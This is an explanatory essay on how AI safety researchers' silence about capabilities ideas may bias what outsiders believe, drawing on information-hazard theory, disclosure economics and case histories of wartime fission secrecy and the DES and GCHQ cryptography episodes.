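# Safety researchers' silence about AI capabilities ideas and its effect on the public record

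## What is withheld, and how silence can bias a record

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Several large companies are trying to build it. Some people who study the subject think building it could end in catastrophe, and that fear affects what a number of them publish. A researcher who has worked out how to make AI systems learn faster, or why the usual way of building them will stall, may tell only a few trusted colleagues, since anyone who reads the idea can use it. Physicists faced the same choice over nuclear fission, and cryptographers and biologists have faced it since.

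Legislators, forecasters and journalists mostly do not build AI systems, so they rely on what experts say in public. Those experts already disagree about whether AGI is coming and whether it would be dangerous. If some experts keep quiet for reasons connected with their beliefs, outsiders get a biased sample of expert opinion, even though nobody has lied to them. The size and direction of that bias are harder to determine than they first seem.

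A *capabilities idea* is one that would help someone build a more able AI system. It can be a clear account of what present systems lack. A *capability critique* is an argument that a particular way of building AI will fall short, and it must say why. "It will never work" does not qualify, because it gives a builder nothing to act on. A *safety-minded researcher* is one who thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and lets that affect what they publish. The *public record* is whatever an outsider can read or watch, including papers, posts, talks, interviews and forecasts. A *timeline* is a person's estimate of when AI will reach some high level of ability, often AGI.

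### Why a list of flaws can double as a plan

The case for keeping quiet rests on the idea of an information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread. The paper deliberately leaves out the harms of false information.

Some information is hazardous because of its specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Bostrom uses the term "idea hazard" for a general idea that is dangerous even without details. One of his examples is the idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction, which may be all the guidance a capable developer needs. He also describes attention hazards, where the idea is already in print and drawing attention to it does the damage. Someone looking for a way to do harm has a vast number of possibilities to search, and a pointer to the promising ones saves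 much of that work.

An AI laboratory has the same search problem, though it is not trying to do harm. It could put its people and computers to work on hundreds of possible improvements, and it does not know which of them matter. An accurate account of what present systems lack shortens the list. For example, around 1990, recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, had great trouble learning connections between distant items. Sepp Hochreiter worked out why in 1991. The correction signal that training relies on tended to shrink at every step back through the sequence until almost nothing remained. This capability critique also described most of what a better design had to do. The network that Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, called long short-term memory, contains a channel whose purpose is to stop the signal from shrinking.

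Few complaints about AI would help a laboratory improve its systems. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay from around the time of GPT-5's release, suggests that AI may have lacked memory, continuous learning, judgement or insight, but its author admits to not knowing what is missing. A laboratory learns almost nothing from such a list. A critique becomes useful to developers once it explains the mechanism of the failure, but that explanation is also what would convince an outsider, so a version that is safe to publish tends to persuade nobody. Sceptics who fear AI, including Kaj Sotala, have written about facing this dilemma.

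The *acceleration cost* of a publication is the harm it does by bringing dangerous AI sooner than it would otherwise have come. This depends on how soon someone else would have had the same idea. If a laboratory was going to reach the idea in the spring anyway, publishing it in the winter brings things forward by a few months at most. *AGI in sight*, an essay by safety-minded authors at the AI company Conjecture, said they could think of no obstacle to AGI that they expected to last more than six months once somebody worked on it. Even if they were right, publishing could still speed things up, because the six months begin only when somebody decides to put in the effort, and a published diagnosis is the kind of thing that prompts that decision.

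Fear of catastrophe is only one reason to say nothing. Bostrom's catalogue also lists the risk that a rival firm obtains one's intellectual property, which companies guard against with nondisclosure agreements, among other measures. He also mentions serious academics who avoid topics that attract cranks, for fear of looking like cranks themselves. A company researcher who never mentions a flaw in the company's method may be worried about the fate of the world or may have signed a contract that forbids it. Often both are true, and an outsider can't tell which one explains the silence.

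### Which way the record tilts

When researchers hold back reasons to think that AGI is near, such as a small test in which a training method did far better than expected, progress looks slower to outsiders than it is. They then overestimate how long AGI will take, and governments prepare too late.

Holding back reasons to think that AGI is far away has the opposite effect and makes timelines too short. The people who could explain what AGI still requires do not, so readers see the optimists' full case but not the doubters' arguments. A forecaster who asks what the obstacle is and gets no answer will reasonably give the doubt less weight.

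Silence about a flaw in a rival's method need not change the expected date of AGI. If that method is the only route to AGI, hiding the flaw makes AGI look closer. But suppose a researcher privately thinks that the popular method is a dead end and that a neglected one would succeed quickly. Withholding both thoughts shifts the estimated date in opposite directions, and the effects could cancel out. Outsiders would then estimate the date correctly but expect AGI to come from the wrong method. That mistake matters for a government, which might write rules around the popular method's enormous computing needs when the neglected one needs very little. A safety-minded researcher may also have an active reason to hide the flaw, since a competitor who spends money on a dead end gets no closer to AGI.

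So the news that experts are holding something back should not, taken alone, move anyone's timeline in either direction.

### A hypothetical hundred researchers

Silence can bias the record through a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when something related to the question filters what people observe. If researchers stayed silent at random, the record would contain less but still be fair on average. It becomes biased when the *speaking rate*, the share of people holding a given view who state it publicly, differs from one view to another.

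In an invented example, 60 of 100 researchers doubt that a certain method will lead to AGI and 40 expect it to. Half of each group fears catastrophe. Only one in five of the worried doubters speaks, because their doubts come with reasons that a builder could use. Half of the worried believers speak, as do four in five of the researchers who aren't worried.

| Hypothetical group | True number | Speaking rate | Number the public sees |
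|---|---|---|---|
| Worried doubters | 30 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Unworried doubters | 30 | 0.8 | 24 |
| Worried believers | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Unworried believers | 20 | 0.8 | 16 |

The public sees 30 doubters and 26 believers, so doubters appear to make up 54% of researchers when the true share is 60%. That error is small, but the composition of the two camps is much further off. Only 6 of the 30 visible doubters, or 20%, fear catastrophe, when the true share is half. Of the 16 visible worried researchers, 10 expect the method to work, although 30 of all 50 worried researchers doubt it.

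In this hypothetical population, fear of AI and confidence in the current method are unrelated, but an outsider would conclude from this that they go together, and that people who doubt the method are mostly relaxed about the risks. Someone who makes this mistake will take each new technical doubt as a sign that there is nothing to worry about.

If the two low rates were swapped, so that half of the worried doubters spoke and only a fifth of the worried believers did, the public would see 39 doubters and 20 believers. The doubters' share would rise to 66%, so they would be overrepresented instead of underrepresented, even though nobody's opinion had changed. If a fifth of each worried group spoke, the public would see 30 doubters and 20 believers, which matches the true split, but both camps would look far less worried than they are.

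In these figures, the visible odds of doubters to believers equal the true odds times the ratio of doubters' average speaking rate to believers'. In the original version, the true odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Doubters speak at an average rate of 0.5 and believers at 0.65, so the visible odds are 1.5 × 0.5/0.65, or about 1.15, which is 30 to 26. Light silence on one side can therefore skew the visible odds, even though heavy silence shared equally would not.

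Dividing each visible number in the table by its speaking rate recovers the true number. For example, 6/0.2 gives the 30 worried doubters, and 24/0.8 gives the 30 unworried ones. Pollsters make a similar correction when they give extra weight to the kinds of people who seldom answer the phone, but they can use a census to find out how many such people there are. Outsiders to AI research see only six worried doubters, and to work out the speaking rate they would already have to know the total of 30, which is the number they are trying to find.

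Correcting for silence with a guessed speaking rate can make the estimate worse. Suppose an outsider reasonably assumes that all worried researchers speak at the same rate of 0.5. The six visible worried doubters become 12, the estimate for the whole population becomes 42 doubters to 40 believers, and the doubters' share drops to 51%, which is further from the truth than the raw 54%. A lower guess adds more error. At a common rate of 0.1, the six become 60, but the ten visible worried believers become 100, and the doubters' share falls to 43%. Small numbers also add noise. At a true rate of 0.2, each visible worried doubter stands for five, so one person's decision to give an interview shifts the estimate by five people. If nobody in a group speaks, this method cannot estimate the group's size, because there is no visible count to divide by the rate.

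### Why silence does not give the speaker away

Outsiders might not need speaking rates if they treated silence with suspicion. Economists have a well-known argument that this is enough, at least in a market.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses boxes of apples to show why a seller would disclose what he knows. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the number. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller foresees this and discloses the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several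 pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. Buyers assume that whatever he withholds is unfavourable, so his best policy is to disclose everything that bears on the purchase.

Economists call the process unravelling. In *Disclosure and Choice*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) explain that whoever has the best possible news discloses it to avoid being grouped with people whose news is worse. The person with the second-best news then has the best news among those still silent and the same reason to disclose it, and so on.

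If AI researchers behaved like this seller, their silence would do little harm. But Milgrom noted that his proof requires the buyer to be able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested letting the amount of data vary in a way no one could verify, but did not pursue the idea.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not affect the firm's future earnings. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), one of his answers is that a manager may have no evidence, and one who has some can pretend to have none. Unravelling stops because nobody can prove a lack of evidence.

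In the apple example, the unravelling stops partway if an unlabelled box may be one that nobody has counted. Suppose that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and that the seller has counted the apples in only three boxes out of four. Buyers end up valuing an unlabelled box at about 33 apples, so the seller profits by keeping quiet about any counted box that holds fewer. Uncounted boxes make up a quarter of the total and hold 50 apples on average. Counted boxes with fewer than 33 apples make up another quarter and average about 17, so the average across both groups is about 33. As it becomes more likely that the seller has counted, the cut-off falls. It reaches zero when buyers are certain that the seller has counted, which is Grossman's result.

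AI researchers look much more like Dye's managers than like Grossman's seller. A researcher who writes nothing about why a method will stall may have a devastating argument or none. Announcing "I have a reason but cannot share it" hardly helps, because someone with no reason can say the same thing. Grossman described a version of this difficulty, writing that a doctor who wanted to explain a contribution to ulcer research might first have to put the patient through four years of medical school, whereas the claim to be the world's best ulcer doctor is easy to make and close to impossible to check.

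*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) cites an older finding that when disclosure costs something, sellers whose news is below a certain quality keep it to themselves. A certification fee, for example, is much the same for good and bad products, so the sellers with the least to show stay silent. But a researcher who worries about accelerating AI expects more harm from publishing a better idea, and so has more reason to withhold strong ideas than weak ones. If safety-minded researchers do reason this way, their silence is more likely to hide strong ideas, and a reader who takes it for weakness, as Grossman's buyers do, will draw the wrong conclusion.

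The market argument also assumes that everyone knows what the speaker wants. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) points out that Grossman and Milgrom assume a speaker who always wants to push beliefs in one direction, and finds that without this assumption, partial disclosure or none can be a stable outcome. An apple seller always wants the box to seem fuller. But a safety-minded researcher may want legislators to think AGI is near, so that they act, and investors to think it is far, so that they don't invest. Readers who can't tell which answer the researcher would consider worst can't interpret silence by assuming the worst.

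### True results, false beliefs

Outsiders may be misled even if everything that reaches them is genuine. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) starts with the tobacco industry, which in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that played up research favourable to cigarettes. The industry also paid for its own research and published the results that suited it. The researchers built a simulation to test whether selection alone could have misled people.

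In the simulation, scientists compare two treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A succeeds half the time. Treatment B is slightly better and succeeds with probability 0.5 + ε, but the scientists know only that it is either that much better or that much worse than A. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, those who lean towards B try it *n* times, the scientists share results with their neighbours in the network, and they all update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Policymakers run no trials. They listen to some of the scientists and start with a belief in B below one half. The simulation then adds a propagandist, who sees every result and passes on to the policymakers only those in which B did badly.

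Over a wide range of settings, by the time all the scientists are more than 99% sure that B is better, the policymakers are nearly certain that A is better. This happens even though nobody in this set-up fakes or suppresses a result.

The propagandist relies on honest experiments that mislead by chance. With ε at 0.05 and ten trials per experiment, B succeeds fewer than five times in about a quarter of experiments, so twenty scientists testing it produce around five misleading results each round. With a thousand trials per experiment, fewer than one in a thousand would mislead, and the propagandist would have almost nothing to send. Weatherall and colleagues describe the outcome as a tug of war. On average, a policymaker's belief in B next round equals the present belief multiplied by two factors, one from the scientists that is always above 1 and one from the propagandist that is always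 below 1. If the product is below 1, belief drifts towards the falsehood, and it drifts further the longer the scientists take to agree. It helps if policymakers listen to more scientists, but adding scientists to the field often doesn't help if each policymaker still listens to the same few, because the extra experiments give the propagandist more results to choose from.

In another variant, a journalist with no malice reported one result for each side every round to be fair. Policymakers still approached the truth, but much more slowly than when the journalist reported every result.

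Silence for safety's sake involves no propagandist, and it removes evidence, whereas the tobacco pamphlet repeated some of it. It is closer to another bias the authors mention, the "file drawer" effect, in which scientists leave null results unpublished and so skew the evidence for everyone, including themselves. The tug of war still applies, because each researcher who goes quiet is one fewer whom policymakers hear, which brings the scientists' factor down towards 1. If nobody promoted the other side, and if researchers' findings didn't affect whether they spoke, policymakers would only learn more slowly. But if a company with a product to sell promotes the other side, it can win over policymakers whom the scientists would have persuaded had they all spoken, even if every statement on both sides is sincere and accurate.

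The simulation cannot be used to estimate how large the effect is for AI. Its evidence consists of interchangeable trials of one quantity, whereas arguments about AGI vary greatly in quality, and one good argument may outweigh a hundred poor ones. The remedy it supports, consulting more scientists, also depends on those scientists being willing to talk.

### The pressure to publish too much

The silence has held so far, but often it will not, because one person is enough to break it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon spread widely.

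Suppose each of *N* people wants to act only if acting would do good on balance, and each relies on a private estimate that equals the true value plus a random error. If the true value is negative and each person has a probability *p* of misjudging it as positive, the probability that at least one person acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a true value of −1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, one person alone would act about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that somebody acts is about one half, and with twenty it is 97%. This happens even though everyone means well and their errors are not biased in either direction, because the outcome depends on the most optimistic person, whose estimate is probably too high. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

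"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" recommends that people who can each act alone talk to one another, defer to the group, or at least require a higher estimated benefit before acting alone. In a version of its model where the true value is uncertain, the best policy for two people is to act only when the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 standard deviations of the error. For four people, the threshold is 1 standard deviation. A researcher who follows this advice to avoid publishing too much will therefore withhold an idea that he or she thinks is mildly worth publishing.

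People disagree about whether the remedy is needed. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history is not clearly on their side, and cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong to. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its reply on that concession. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes a narrower complaint, that people have come to treat the curse as a flaw in any group of agents. Bostrom and colleagues would have to agree partly, since they say that sufficiently rational agents can allow for the curse without communicating, so it affects people who act on their own first estimate.

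The unilateralist's curse also reverses when each member of a group can block an action. Someone is then too likely to block it, and good initiatives fail. This can happen to a paper with five authors who can each veto publication, or to a finding that must pass several internal reviewers at a company.

Together, the curse and speaking rates suggest which ideas are likely to stay hidden. Suppose that thirty people independently hold the same critique and each has a one-in-five chance of publishing it. The chance that it stays private is about one in a thousand, so the public record will almost certainly contain the argument, though it will greatly undercount the people who hold it. If only three people have thought of it, the chance that it stays private is about one half. If the thirty instead work under a shared rule, such as a policy of *nondisclosed by default*, under which results stay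 internal unless someone decides to release them, they no longer make separate decisions about publishing. An argument that everyone inside the institution knows may then be unknown outside it. Some institutions choose a middle course, *managed access*, in which they publish the general finding and give the sensitive details only to people they have vetted.

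## Fission and cryptography, 1939 to 1998: what outsiders believed while experts kept quiet

While experts keep quiet, nobody outside can tell how far their silence has misled the public. Outsiders can compare what the public believed with what the experts knew only if the participants talk or the archives open, as has happened in nuclear physics and in cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes.

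### Szilard's campaign and Joliot's refusal

In January 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard heard that chemists in Germany had split the uranium nucleus by hitting it with a neutron. He saw at once that the fragments might release more neutrons, which could split other nuclei in a chain reaction that might power a bomb. He wanted physicists in Britain, France and the United States to publish nothing on the subject if these neutrons were detected. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, answered "Nuts!" According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi considered a chain reaction a remote possibility, with a chance of about 10%, and their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if we may die of it.

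*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the campaign for secrecy from physicists' papers and interviews. By early April 1939 Szilard and his friends had persuaded a laboratory in Washington, two prominent British physicists and the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper, to join. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They had already published the finding that fission releases neutrons, and they doubted that every laboratory would keep the pact. They had also learned of a press release that seemed to show the secret was already out in America, though it was about a different, harmless kind of neutron. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed in both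 countries.

*Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of how people reacted to the discovery of fission, describes it as "common knowledge" in 1939 that a bomb had come closer. But physicists could still hide whether a chain reaction would work in practice, and with which materials.

### The graphite measurement

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and got an encouragingly low figure. Szilard suggested keeping it secret. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the head of the department, sided with Szilard, and the figure stayed private.

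That summer Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee released the harmless ones and held back the rest. He expected to publish those eventually with their original dates, so that the authors would not lose credit. Weart points out that physicists ran this censorship without government participation.

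In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, working in Heidelberg, also measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. Absorption is given in millibarns, with higher numbers meaning that more neutrons are lost. Werner Heisenberg had predicted about 3 millibarns for carbon, and another German physicist had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8. Bothe and Jensen got 7.5, give or take 1, and Bothe concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The German project turned to heavy water and never had enough of it. The French had also chosen heavy water, and when they fled to England in 1940 the British followed their lead. Weart thinks that publishing the American value could have changed the direction of all these groups' work, and might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

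Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute the German part of that story. They reexamined the wartime reports and simulated Bothe's experiment with modern data. Bothe had used an inaccurate figure for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, as had Fermi, but correcting it only lowers the absorption of Bothe's graphite from 9.2 to about 7.7 millibarns, compared with about 3.2 for pure carbon. Most of the difference came from boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons, and Bothe's graphite contained too much of it to be practical.

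Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, found the boron a few months after Bothe's experiment. The German army's review of February 1942 acknowledged his finding but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. Germany was also desperately short of coke, which its steel industry needed and from which graphite is made. The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too, until they found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42. Even their secret number was uncertain, since Fermi's group measured 3.0 millibarns in 1940 and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. Park and colleagues suspect that the 1940 figure came so close to the modern one because an error in the method offset the effect of impurities in the graphite.

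If they are right, German physicists would have learned from the published number that purer graphite was worth having, which Hanle had already partly worked out, but they would still have lacked the coke to make it. The files establish what the Germans believed and that the belief lasted, for practical purposes, until the war ended. The dispute is mostly about what the Germans would have done if they had known better, which the files can't establish.

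### What Flyorov could read in the journals

One outsider, Georgy Flyorov, inferred from the silence that the Americans must have a secret project. Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the wartime military, had looked through American journals and found no new papers on nuclear physics. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project, according to a review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in *The New York Review of Books* (1995). Dyakov and Gurevich (2013), in *Participation in the Soviet Atomic Project*, date the disappearance of open papers on uranium to the middle of 1940, when Breit's committee started work.

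Flyorov had an unusually good clue, because a busy field had stopped publishing all at once and he knew roughly what its members had been working on. Even so, he could infer only that a project existed, and he learned nothing about graphite from the missing papers. If a researcher has never written about a subject, nobody will notice a gap in their publications when they keep quiet about it.

His letter may not have mattered much. By October 1941, a Soviet agent had already passed Moscow a British report on the feasibility of a bomb, though the intelligence chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), the historian says that Stalin ordered a project on 28 September 1942, after further intelligence about German work.

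Soviet scientists had also learned a good deal from papers already in print. Maslov (1941), in a *Letter to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, argued for a military programme mainly by citing research published abroad. Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, had hesitated to publish a paper on how to calculate the amount of uranium a chain reaction needs, but he went ahead. Holloway says that two Soviet physicists used the paper to work out that about ten kilograms could be enough for a bomb.

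### The Data Encryption Standard and its unexplained tables

The secret about graphite was a measurement, and its importance depended on the state of the German coke supply. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cleaner test, because its whole design was public and the experts kept quiet only about the reasons for it.

IBM developed DES around 1974, and the US government adopted it in 1977 to protect its unclassified data. DES is a block cipher that scrambles a message in blocks of 64 bits, using a secret 56-bit key. Anyone with the key can unscramble the message.

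DES splits the block into two 32-bit halves and scrambles them in sixteen rounds. In each round, it puts one half through a function that depends on the key, then combines the result with the other half using XOR, which gives 0 when two bits are the same and 1 when they differ. The halves then swap roles.

The function splits the 32 bits among eight substitution tables, or S-boxes, with some bits going to two tables. Each table takes six bits that have been XORed with six bits of the key and outputs four bits. The function then rearranges the combined output bits and returns them.

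The cipher's security depends on its tables. All the other steps are linear, so if the tables were linear too, an attacker could write the whole cipher as a set of simple equations and solve for the key. The government published the tables in full, but IBM would not explain how it had chosen the numbers. In 1976, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere analyzed the tables and worked out several of the rules behind them, but did not learn what the rules were for.

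Many people suspected that the Data Encryption Standard had a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let the National Security Agency (NSA) read messages without the key. The NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had a motive to plant one, and it had the opportunity because it had advised IBM on the design.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated and released a four-page summary of a classified study, the *Unclassified Summary: Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978). It concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the algorithm. The agency had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes and certified that, to the best of its knowledge, the cipher had no statistical or mathematical weaknesses.

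The summary also recorded a complaint from a 1977 government workshop that nobody could fully assess DES because IBM would not share all of its design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA's testing had turned up sensitive information, which the agency had asked it not to discuss in public. So by 1978 outsiders knew that IBM was withholding something at the NSA's request. They could not tell whether it was a weakness or a strength, because a government hiding a trapdoor could have issued the same denial and given the same excuse.

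### Differential cryptanalysis

In the late 1980s, two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, independently discovered differential cryptanalysis, a method of attack that experts had kept secret. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains how it works.

The attacker needs a way to get messages he chooses encrypted under the secret key. He picks two that differ in a few known places and tracks the difference between them through the cipher. If two bits differ and the cipher XORs both with the same key bit, they still differ, whatever the key bit is. The attacker therefore knows the difference between the two inputs to a table without knowing either input.

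The attacker can make a good guess at the output difference, though he can't be sure of it. For a given input difference, the 64 possible inputs form 32 pairs. If the output differences were evenly distributed, each of the 16 possible values would occur for two pairs. Real tables are uneven. In the first DES table, one input difference produces a particular output difference for 8 of the 32 pairs, so the attacker can guess right a quarter of the time instead of a sixteenth.

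The attacker then chains these guesses from round to round to predict the difference at the end. The chain very rarely holds, so he has to encrypt an enormous number of pairs. When a pair has the predicted difference, he assumes it followed the predicted path. He can then infer roughly what happened inside the tables in the last round and work back to bits of the key.

Coppersmith, who had helped design the S-boxes in DES, disclosed that IBM's team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and called it the "T attack" internally. They had chosen the S-boxes to weaken the attack. Of the 32 pairs of inputs with a given difference, no more than 8 could produce the same output difference. They also arranged the shuffling between rounds so that a difference in one S-box would soon spread to others, forcing the attacker to guess more often.

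The best route they could not close off involves three neighbouring tables in every second round. The chance that all three behave as the attacker wants is 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234. Biham and Shamir found a way to skip some rounds at the beginning and end, leaving twelve, so the attacker needs this to happen six times in a row. The odds against that are about 160 trillion to one.

This is also roughly the number of chosen messages that Biham and Shamir's attack on the full cipher requires, 2^47.2 or about 1.6 × 10^14. Trying every key would take 2^56 attempts, or about 7.2 × 10^16, which is some 450 times as many. The attack is still much harder in practice than a key search, and Coppersmith called it infeasible. A key search runs on the attacker's own machine, but the differential attack requires the attacker to induce somebody who holds the secret key to encrypt more than a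 million gigabytes of the attacker's text.

IBM was hiding a strength in the tables, not the weakness the critics suspected. Coppersmith explains that publishing the design criteria would have revealed the attack, which works against many other ciphers, and so would have reduced the United States' lead over other countries. IBM kept quiet after discussions with the NSA. As with a capability critique, the details that would have convinced people were also the details others could use.

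People who assumed the worst about the designers' silence were wrong, unlike Grossman's apple buyers, because the designers had a reason to keep quiet that was unrelated to the quality of what they were selling.

Coppersmith was defending his own work twenty years later, but readers can check most of his account themselves. The tables have been in print since the 1970s, and anyone can confirm that they obey the rules by counting the entries. The encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard* notes that the tables resist the attack much better than randomly chosen ones would. This eased some of the suspicion after 1990, before IBM had confirmed anything. Only the 1974 date and the motive rest on Coppersmith's word, and the Senate summary supports him on the motive, since it recorded the NSA's request for silence long before outsiders could have known the reason for it.

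The attack stayed secret for about sixteen years, until several people worked it out at almost the same time. Bert den Boer published some of the ideas in 1988, Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining the method, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, shortly before Biham and Shamir did. Outsiders waited another four years for IBM's explanation.

The silence did some damage in the meantime, mostly to people designing ciphers without knowing about the attack. Murphy broke a four-round version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, with twenty chosen messages. DES has sixteen rounds, so it isn't fair to compare that with the 160 trillion messages needed for DES, but someone who knew what IBM knew probably wouldn't have proposed a cipher that could be broken with twenty.

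Outsiders who assumed that IBM's silent designers knew every possible attack would have overestimated them. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui developed linear cryptanalysis, which needs less text than the differential attack and does not require the attacker to choose that text. One of IBM's design rules happened to help against it. Coppersmith describes a stronger rule that would have helped more, but as far as he can remember, it was not among the criteria.

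### Where the critics were right

The same critics also said that the key was too short, and this criticism was much better founded. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, the best known of the critics, published an estimate that a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, could try all 2^56 keys in about twenty hours. On average it would find the right one in half that time. They put the machine's cost at about $20 million, which a large intelligence agency could afford.

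The overwhelming majority of the scientists consulted by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought the Data Encryption Standard (DES) was secure enough for at least five to ten years. According to the committee, officials of the National Bureau of Standards told a government workshop in 1976 that searching for a DES key would take 17,000 years on their existing machines. Most participants thought a special machine would cost $10 million to $12 million and take two to ten years to build, and that each search would then take between six months and ten years. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. The committee did not try to settle the argument, but it found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key would be sufficient.

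In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a key-search machine for less than $250,000 and found a DES key in 56 hours. The machine cost about an eightieth of what Diffie and Hellman had estimated twenty-one years earlier.

The critics had correctly identified the part of the cipher that would fail first, and the government was still renewing the standard in 1993. They were also right to suspect the NSA's influence, although the agency had weakened the key and not the tables. The machine does not show that their 1977 estimate was accurate, because nobody is publicly known to have built one at the time, and the majority's five to ten years had run out long before this one was built.

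The critics were right about the key because they needed only its length and a forecast of chip prices to judge it, and both were available to anyone. They were wrong about the tables because they had to guess what IBM and the NSA knew.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Outsiders knew that there was a secret in the DES affair, but they did not know that GCHQ, the British government's codebreaking agency, was keeping one too. Until the 1970s, outsiders believed that two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, for example by sending it with a courier. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that this was unnecessary in principle, because the recipient could publish one key for locking messages and keep to himself a different key for unlocking them.

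Ellis had no practical way to do it. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, based on the difficulty of working out which two large prime numbers someone has multiplied together. Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found another method soon afterwards. The agency published none of this.

Diffie and Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and in 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised a practical system very close to the one Clifford Cocks had already developed at GCHQ. The academic researchers received the credit for two decades. GCHQ disclosed its work in December 1997, a few weeks after its cryptographer James Ellis died.

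The public therefore got the idea of public-key cryptography about six years late and a working method about four years late, but took twenty-seven years to learn where the idea had first appeared. That last delay did a different kind of harm, because the academic rediscovery of the mathematics didn't reveal that government cryptographers already knew it. Someone estimating in 1985 how far government cryptographers were ahead of the universities would have counted public-key cryptography as an academic first, when it was actually evidence of a government lead.

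### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Once academics were making such discoveries on their own, the NSA could no longer keep them secret by saying nothing. In July 1977 an engineer named Joseph Meyer warned a professional society that its members' discussions of codes might break export law. Newspapers reported that he worked for the NSA. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that he had written on his own initiative and that the government had not harassed researchers. But it also concluded that the vague rules created uncertainty that was bad for scholarship. Researchers who can't tell what the law forbids may hold back harmless papers.

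The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wanted a more definite arrangement. At the agency's request, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system in which authors would send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes or for a paper to be withheld, but authors could refuse.

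Breit had run much the same arrangement in 1940, but he was a physicist writing to other physicists while the German army was overrunning France. The NSA made its request in peacetime and had its own interest in keeping other people's codes weak.

George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, was the only member who dissented. In 1978 the government had put a secrecy order on one of his inventions, then lifted it after protests. Davida argued that civilian computers needed better protection, which required open research, and that the NSA should keep its advantage by staying ahead of everyone else.

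The history of DES gives him some support. An American review system would not have covered the people who rediscovered differential cryptanalysis, since Biham and Shamir worked in Israel, Murphy in Britain and den Boer in the Netherlands. But IBM's silence had by then kept a powerful attack out of print for seven years and would keep it out for about nine more, which is a long time if the aim is only to delay.

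### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Cryptographers kept these secrets inside a government agency, or at a company following an agency's wishes. The agencies wanted to stay ahead of other countries and did not fear cryptography itself. A safety-minded AI researcher who keeps an idea private may want nobody to have it, including their own government, and usually decides this alone or with a few friends. No archive will collect records of these decisions for an official to sort through and release later.

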